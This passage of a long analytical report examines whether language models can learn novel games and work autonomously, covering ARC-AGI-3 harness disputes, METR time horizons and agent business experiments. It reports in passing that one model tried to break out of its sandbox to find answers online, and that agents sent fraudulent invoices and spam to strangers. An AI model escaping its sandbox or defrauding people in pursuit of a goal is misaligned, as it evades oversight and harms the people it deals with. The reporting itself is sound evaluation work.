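| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

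ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an even lower score, 0.18%, for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the spring models. So the best score under the standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% within about six months. The gap between the two columns caused most of the argument.

### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short instructions: you are playing a game, your goal is to win, and your whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The harness provides no tools. The model can see earlier moves and its own replies, but the harness discards a reasoning model's private chain of thought after every move. It also drops the oldest messages once the record passes 175,000 characters.

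OpenAI thought the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The company trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, and ChatGPT works that way. The standard harness gave Sol a record of its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

OpenAI ran Sol with two settings that it offers to developers who use its models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a record that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

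ARC Prize had a reason for being strict. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% both ways. A harness can contain so much human advice about particular games that a high score reveals little about the model. (The 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to play, so its failures weren't simply a matter of eyesight.)

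However, OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted this in his reply to the company. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

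When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. It called the harness with OpenAI's settings the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize reports the results and total costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
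| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the results with the adapter, but it mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where the worst result came from low effort rather than from no reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model may do enough of that thinking privately to hurt its results, because the harness discards private reasoning.

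### Whether the harness earned the score

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. That comparison was unfair. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

But the title overstates the effect of the settings. Sol had the same two settings in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3%, on the easier public games. If the settings were responsible for Astra's result, they should have raised Sol's score much more. Astra needed them to reach 99.9%, but it was also far better at the games than Sol.

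The dispute is partly about what counts as "the model." A language model has no memory between calls, so testers have to decide how much of its earlier output to include in each new call. In the ordinary autoregressive loop, everything the model has written stays in its context. The standard harness removes most of that text, and the adapter restores it, except for what compaction condenses. The adapter score is therefore more direct evidence of whether an autoregressive model can learn a new game, because the standard score also depends on a separate skill, writing notes that are good enough to start again from.

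The comparison with people supports the same choice, because ARC Prize's testers had no notepad but could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier.

ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, and a common interface is clearly useful for comparing companies' models. Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. But models are also getting better under the handicap of the standard harness, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 81.2%.

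Giving a model programming tools is a bigger change. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) describes an experiment by the developer Jeremy Berman, who put Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary coding environment with a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. His prompt did not specify which tools to build. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, including search programs for 23 of the 25 public games and working simulators of nine. It scored 96.2% at a total cost of about $540. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same environment, and in 7 of its 25 sessions it tried to get out of the sandbox and look for answers online.

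Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models more direction in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models, though it used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. These scores measure the model and harness together, but neither system came with the rules of the games, so the model still had to discover them.

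### Fewer moves than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either to misunderstand a game or, once it understands the game, to play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that an AI would still need many more moves than people, even when it won.

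Astra's notes suggest that it managed this by tracking positions and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for three changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened.

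This comes close to what LeCun meant by a world model, although Astra wrote its version in text and code and LeCun wanted abstract representations. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models, called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, added that the main question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

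Action counts don't measure efficiency in terms of money or prior knowledge. Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt, before bonuses. Chollet's formula also takes prior knowledge into account, and Astra came to each game with knowledge from an enormous amount of training. Its result shows that it now learns new games from little experience, but doesn't show that it acquired this ability efficiently.

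### How an open system learns a game

Astra's reasoning is hidden, but competition entries can be inspected. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion weights. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at lower precision so that it could run on one graphics card.

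Suppose that a game shows a yellow square and a grey bar, and that one of the keys moves the square to the right. The system might proceed like this:

1. The agent forms a hypothesis, for example that grey bars block the yellow square.
2. It tests the hypothesis with a short batch of actions, such as three moves towards the bar. If the guess is wrong, the agent has wasted only a few moves.
3. If the square stops at the bar, the agent writes the rule in a file of confirmed rules. If the square passes through, the agent records that it has ruled the idea out, so it doesn't waste moves on the same test later.
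4. It saves scripts that it may need again, for instance one that finds the yellow square in the grid or works out a route around the bars.
5. When the text exceeds what the model can take in at once, the agent carries on in a fresh context and uses its files to recover what it has learned.

The system doesn't change the model's weights in response to the test games, and it has no separately trained strategy for exploring. It keeps everything it learns about a game in its context and its files. One entry switched after six hours to weights that Frieder had improved beforehand with reinforcement learning. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately wrote and tested programs before another step reviewed their solutions, and the score was 87.22%.

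Chollet argued in 2024 that new tasks require learning, which prompting a frozen model leaves out. Frieder's system learns outside the model's weights, by guessing, testing and taking notes. A person who solved a game this way would count as having learned it.

The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's June entry, "The Duck", in which a much smaller Qwen model with 27 billion weights played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model's play and that it did better when it improvised. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

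### How new the games were

Companies could have trained their models on games like these. *ARC-AGI-3* warned in the spring that developers might generate thousands of similar games, as they could with the puzzles. ARC Prize excludes systems specially prepared for the test from its official results, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. Every developer had access to the 25 public games from March, and scores then rose very fast.

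Practice of this kind would help less than it did with the puzzles. The designers chose hidden games with different mechanisms, so the rules of a practice game wouldn't carry over. A model could still learn general habits, such as trying each key once and watching what changes, as people do from playing video games. A model that applies such habits to unknown rules is doing much of what Chollet said language models couldn't do, even if it learned the habits from a thousand other games.

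A broader objection is that models reason well only about subjects covered in their training. Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize argued in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate a task if the training data covered the subject well and something could check the answers. They wrote that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. That contrast seems too sharp, since people also reason better about familiar things, but the two conditions fit much of the record. They fit ARC-AGI-3 less well. Its games signal success when a level ends, but nobody had written about the hidden games, and training could prepare a model only with how objects and simple spaces usually behave.

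ARC Prize says that Astra "clears this bar" but doesn't regard the result as AGI. It also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Success in a closed game is only limited evidence that a model could do something like run a business, where it may never be clear which actions caused which results.

### The invention gap

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. They think leading models can now work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally, but they don't consider this invention.

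The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of that distinction. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed where a certain function can equal zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof. Generations of mathematicians had looked for one, and none existed for Claude to retrieve.

This shows that language models can contribute to problems whose solutions they have not seen. It is weaker evidence that they can invent, partly because Alpöge took part, so some ideas in the proof may not have come from Claude. Mathematics also meets both of ARC Prize's conditions unusually well, since the models were trained on a great deal of it and a proof can be checked step by step.

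A model's research results don't show how well it handles an unfamiliar game. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, according to OpenAI. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and 38.3% on the easier public games after OpenAI had improved the settings. So a model can solve a problem that defeated experts for decades and still be worse than an average person at learning a simple game. A task can be new in at least two ways: it may require going beyond what anyone knows in a familiar field, or it may put the model in a situation that nobody has explained. Until Astra, models had been making faster progress with the first kind.

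In 2024, Chollet claimed that language models were very poor at assembling a new method from known pieces, which is what playing an unknown game well requires. The invention gap is a different claim, that models can assemble known pieces but can't create new ones. Anyone who makes it now has conceded that models can do the assembly, and is asking for something harder that most people would also struggle to do.

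### Verdict

Chollet was right about the models he was describing, which answered without a reasoning stage. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such models still did poorly in March 2026, even on the first version of the benchmark.

The claim that no autoregressive model can handle new kinds of task is false, unless one excludes reasoning models from that class. Chollet had asked to see many cases of a model adapting to something truly new, and Astra learned 55 hidden games almost perfectly, with no instructions and usually in fewer moves than people needed. This evidence is not conclusive, because Astra may have practiced on similar games, but it would be very hard to explain as retrieval of stored solutions.

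Systems built around models have also passed the test, including open systems that run on a single graphics card. Doubt remains about tasks that have no fixed rules and no clear signal of success. None of the test's three versions includes such tasks.

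## Whether models can work alone for hours

When LeCun and others doubted that language models could act autonomously, they had in mind much longer and looser work than an ARC-AGI-3 game.

### Degrees of autonomy

An agent can act alone to different degrees:

- It carries out a task without help, following steps that someone has laid out.
- It chooses the steps itself, given only the result that someone wants.
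- It recovers from surprises, such as a missing file or a repair that breaks something else.
- It chooses its own goals.

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug has chosen the goal, but the agent still has to find the cause and notice if its repair doesn't work.

LeCun denied that language models could choose the steps of a long task or recover from mistakes along the way, because he thought both required a world model. Kambhampati denied that a model could reliably choose steps that fit together unless an outside program checked them. Chollet expected models to fail when they met a surprise unlike anything in their training. None of the three based his argument on whether models can choose their own goals, so an agent that worked for hours towards somebody else's goal would still count against them.

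### Agents in 2023

AutoGPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, made many people think such agents now existed. The user typed in a goal. On each turn, GPT-4 wrote some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command for the program to carry out, such as a web search. By default the user had to approve every command, though a "continuous" mode removed this check. Users soon found that AutoGPT repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished and wandered into side tasks, while their GPT-4 bills kept growing.

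Formal tests had similar results. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. The same team, which later became METR, then built four simple agents around GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The team reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) that the agents completed only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, and made some progress on harder ones.

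Zhou and colleagues built WebArena (2023), a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. The prompt caused some of the failures. One version told the model to stop if it thought a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then gave up on more than half of the tasks that could be done. But removing that instruction raised its score only from 12% to 14%.

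### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has since measured progress by an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it isn't how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

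The measurement has three stages:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, METR treats the task as a two-hour task. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
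2. METR connects a model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Programs score the results. Staff also look for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task asked.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

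If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where a larger $k$ means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments. A curve through those two points has a $k$ of about 0.81 and gives these predictions:

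| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task it had failed would often produce the same failure.

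### From minutes to a day

METR later estimated GPT-4's 50% horizon at about four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about 50 minutes. Horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 runs, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, but it more often gave up too early, which is also a failure to recover.

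In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three ordinary working days. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

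An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's fitted trend. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so they needn't agree exactly.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. This table shows both for three models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
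| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour |

If the 50% horizon were still five to twelve times the 80% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of roughly two to five hours. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so models may soon be fairly dependable on tasks they now complete half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

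### How firm the numbers are

A model's estimated time horizon can be very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. The model had solved nearly every task in the set, leaving few that could show where its limit lay. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks, so it needed harder ones.

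The measured horizons also depend on how the data are analysed. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models, in some cases reducing them by 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the length of the horizons.

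Making tasks ten times longer doesn't always make them harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model needed much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. The early part of the trend therefore made progress look faster than it was, but this doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours.

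Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, though METR measured it on harder tasks than she had in mind.

### Paid projects and professional standards

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

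At first the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Agents often delivered damaged files, left parts out or produced work that looked amateurish. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond software, because these projects are long and varied, and the agent has no automatic way to check that it has finished. However, 41.3% is lower than a 27-hour horizon would suggest for projects of this length, and the test leaves out work that requires talking to the client.

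A result can pass an automatic check and still need more work before anyone can use it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real changes to large open-source programs. Its code passed the project's tests about 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to use as it was, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code. That model is now old, but the difference between passing tests and being ready to use still matters.

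Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), it found that none of six recent models did any task to the standard it expects of its employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

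Fable's average of 82% is compatible with failing every task, because a report can contain most of what an employer wants and still miss the main finding. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, which has to decide whether to keep going or start again.

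METR saw something similar when it tested models on tasks without easily checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results describe late 2026 rather than a fixed limit.

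Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is enormous. By extrapolating from other benchmarks, he estimates that METR's method would have given the best model of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. He compares this with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. His estimate is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

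That ratio is probably much too large. In November METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon must be shorter. The two to five hours suggested above would make the gap about ten- to twenty-five-fold. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But even a tenfold gap would mean that agents fail at many short jobs that an employer would expect them to do based on a benchmark.

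### Running a business

Running a business tests more of what people usually mean by autonomy, because the agent gets a broad aim and must choose the smaller goals itself. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. These models can evidently keep ordering stock, setting prices and tracking their money over a very long series of actions.

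Models have had a harder time finding real customers. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five businesses based on their own ideas. They had $1,000 per business and 77 hours, with no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
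| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least but didn't sell anything. Claude's businesses included same-day funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503.

This is weaker evidence against autonomy than it sounds. The agents set up working businesses with websites, and a few strangers bought from them. Many human founders would also lose money in their first three days, particularly under Andon Labs' ban on cold outreach. Without a human baseline, we cannot tell how much of the loss was due to the models' judgement and how much to the short deadline.

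An earlier experiment had more worrying results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each, and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, after email providers blocked its messages. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent spent most of its time idle, and one chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. (The company cancelled the invoices.)

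Qwen was acting autonomously when it met an obstacle and switched from emails to invoices as another way to pursue its goal. But it lacked the judgement to see that billing strangers for nothing was fraudulent and wouldn't work as a business. An agent can therefore be autonomous enough to do harm even if it isn't competent enough to be useful.

### Why the measurements can mislead in both directions

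Software benchmarks probably overstate how well agents work alone in general. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, so models get the most practice on the kinds of task that are also easiest to benchmark. A software agent can also often run its own tests and learn within seconds that it has made a mistake, while someone choosing a research direction may wait months to find out.

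METR's human completion times add to the overstatement. Its testers start each task without background, like a new employee, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of a newcomer's work. A professional who already knows the project would often finish sooner. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real work also involves other people and changing goals, both of which are hard to put in a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that some of the tasks, or similar ones, may have been in the models' training data.

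Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that they grew at similar rates in several fields, but the horizon for operating a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. This was partly because the models had trouble seeing the screen, so a short horizon in one field doesn't necessarily mean the model can't plan a long task.

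A weak harness can make a model look less autonomous than it is. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and an agent that forgets why it did something will struggle even more over several hours of work. METR tries to avoid underestimating models by choosing and adjusting a harness for each one and checking that the model had enough tokens. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies publish agent scores with too little detail about the harness, prompts and tools for anyone to compare them properly.

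A better harness probably wouldn't fix the failures on Epoch's tasks, though. A harness can prompt a model to review its work, but the review won't help much if the model rates its own draft above a better one.

### How far "cannot act autonomously" still holds

The claim was right about the models of 2023. GPT-4 agents could complete a few short tasks but usually lost track of longer ones, and removing a bad instruction from the harness made little difference.

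The claim that no autoregressive language model can work alone for hours is false. Some now choose their own steps and recover from failures well enough to complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They need a harness to run commands and return the results, but people also need computers for this work, and METR's harness doesn't supply the plan. Kambhampati's narrower claim about planning without outside checks is less affected, because error messages and test results are outside checks by his definition.

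Complete agent systems can carry out long tasks with clear goals, but not reliably enough for an employer to leave the results unchecked. They are much worse at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether they have done it well, and nobody has yet shown that they can run an open-ended project to a professional standard. The failures at Epoch and in the business experiments were failures of judgement, and nothing in them suggests that writing token by token was the cause.

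## What the critics say now, and whether reasoning models refute them

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the critics had to decide whether it was a better language model or a different kind of system. Chollet, Kambhampati and LeCun gave different answers, and each has since changed his position.

### Chollet: a search through chains of thought

ARC Prize changed its account of these models within three months. In September 2024, after testing o1-preview, Mike Knoop wrote on its website that OpenAI had moved from having models memorise answers to having them memorise reasoning, which was still a kind of curve-fitting. In December, after o3 solved 75.7% of the hidden puzzles, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's announcement that the new models had fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", the inability to recombine knowledge for a new task.

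Chollet thought that handling novel tasks required a stock of reusable functions, which language models already had, and a way to combine them into a new program. He speculated that o3 searched among possible chains of thought, each working like a program written in ordinary language. A second model presumably judged which ones were promising, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluates positions when it looks ahead in chess. The announcement contrasts o3 with "single-generation LLMs" without quite denying that o3 is a language model. In a post from about that time, Chollet wrote that calling o1 a language model was about as accurate as calling DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, a convnet, after the type of neural network it contains.

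He also saw two weaknesses. A program written in ordinary language can't be run to check whether it works, so another model has to evaluate it, and that evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. And he thought o3 depended on reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

The second point soon looked doubtful as a general limit, because DeepSeek reported a month later that R1-Zero had learned to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek also tried tree search and a model that scored individual steps, but gave up on both. R1 writes a single chain of thought from beginning to end. OpenAI did not publish o3's design, but its token use can also be explained without tree search. o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a puzzle only when it made 1,024 attempts, which at about 55,000 tokens each come to 56 million.

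In January 2025 Chollet posted that passing the first ARC test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with the unfamiliar, but gave little indication of how much. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, argued that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, two large models without a reasoning stage, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. But o3, a reasoning model, scored only 1% or 2%, so the harder test hardly separated the two kinds of model at that point. By December 2025 ARC Prize considered reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs".

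Chollet then seemed to take some of this back. Around the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, he said in an interview for *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (Fast Company Middle East) that models failed at the games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval". He said they knew more than people but had very little ability to recombine what they knew. He had said much the same about models before o3, and this is hard to reconcile with his claim that the o series had fixed the problem. Perhaps he thought the fix worked for puzzles but not for situations that a model has to explore. He said that a successful model would need a small amount of world modelling and continual learning, so that it could use what it learned on one level in the next.

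GPT-6 Astra did this six months later, without any change to its weights. Chollet had expected a leading model to take about a year to master the games, according to a comment quoting him in a Hacker News thread started by intenex. He thought the result would challenge views that people had formed from earlier models. He has therefore conceded that models can adapt to new tasks, and now says their limit is inventing new ideas.

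### Kambhampati: the checker moves into training

Kambhampati had always accepted that a language model could help produce correct plans if a program checked its work. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), he, Stechly and Valmeekam argue that reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses such a checker during training. After many rounds, the model's first attempt is much more likely to be one the checker would accept, even when the checker is no longer there. Kambhampati describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. LLM-Modulo checks every plan before returning it, but a reasoning model has only learned from the results of past checks, so its next answer may still be wrong.

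This is a fair description of the training, and it helps explain why models have improved fastest where answers are easy to check. It is a weaker defence of Kambhampati's 2023 claim, which was about models planning without an outside checker. Someone who learned arithmetic from a teacher with an answer key can still do arithmetic without the teacher. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no checker when it solved planning problems written in random strings.

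If this explanation is right and the models' ability comes from checkers' verdicts absorbed in training, they should do best on problems like those that had a checker, and worse on others. The models' poor judgement of their own research at Epoch fits this prediction. Their success at unfamiliar games fits less well, unless companies had trained them on many similar games.

### Experiments with wrong and meaningless reasoning

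Kambhampati also objects to calling a model's intermediate text "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues point out that R1-Zero's reward did not depend on whether the steps before its answer were true or followed from each other. The model may write "wait" because text containing that word often precedes a right answer, whether or not the model has detected a mistake.

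His group tested this idea on mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) used A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. A\* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest total when its distance from the start is added to its estimated distance from the goal. The researchers wrote out each run as a trace of the squares listed and explored, with their distances, followed by the path. They trained small transformers from scratch on this text and checked whether the traces the models then wrote were valid runs of A\*.

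Models trained with traces solved far more mazes than models trained only on the finished paths, but they often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. The researchers then replaced each trace in the training data with one from a different maze, while keeping the correct path. Models trained on these mismatched examples did about as well as models trained on the right traces, and did better on some mazes laid out differently from those in training.

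So the traces helped even when they had nothing to do with the maze. In a follow-up, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod and colleagues studied trace length, which people often take as a sign of how hard a model is working. When they removed all the walls, leaving a trivial problem, their models still often wrote very long traces and sometimes failed to produce a path.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering. The models could then solve two artificial problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. Dots carry no information, so the benefit must have come from the extra computation the network does while writing them. But the models needed special training to use the dots, and this kind of computation suits problems with parts that the network can work on at the same time, so it wouldn't remove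 the limit on tracking a long series of swapped cups.

Work on larger models suggests that the order of the steps matters more than whether they are right. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 long chains of thought. Accuracy was only 3.2% lower when the chains ended in wrong answers. Deleting or shuffling the steps lowered accuracy much more.

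These experiments mostly show what training text needs to contain. They don't show whether a trained reasoning model uses the reasoning it writes, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that it does. GPT-6 Astra did much better when the harness preserved its private reasoning between moves, as OpenAI had already found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings that preserved the reasoning also changed how the harness shortened long records, which may account for part of the gain. But if the reasoning had been meaningless filler, discarding it should have made little difference to performance.

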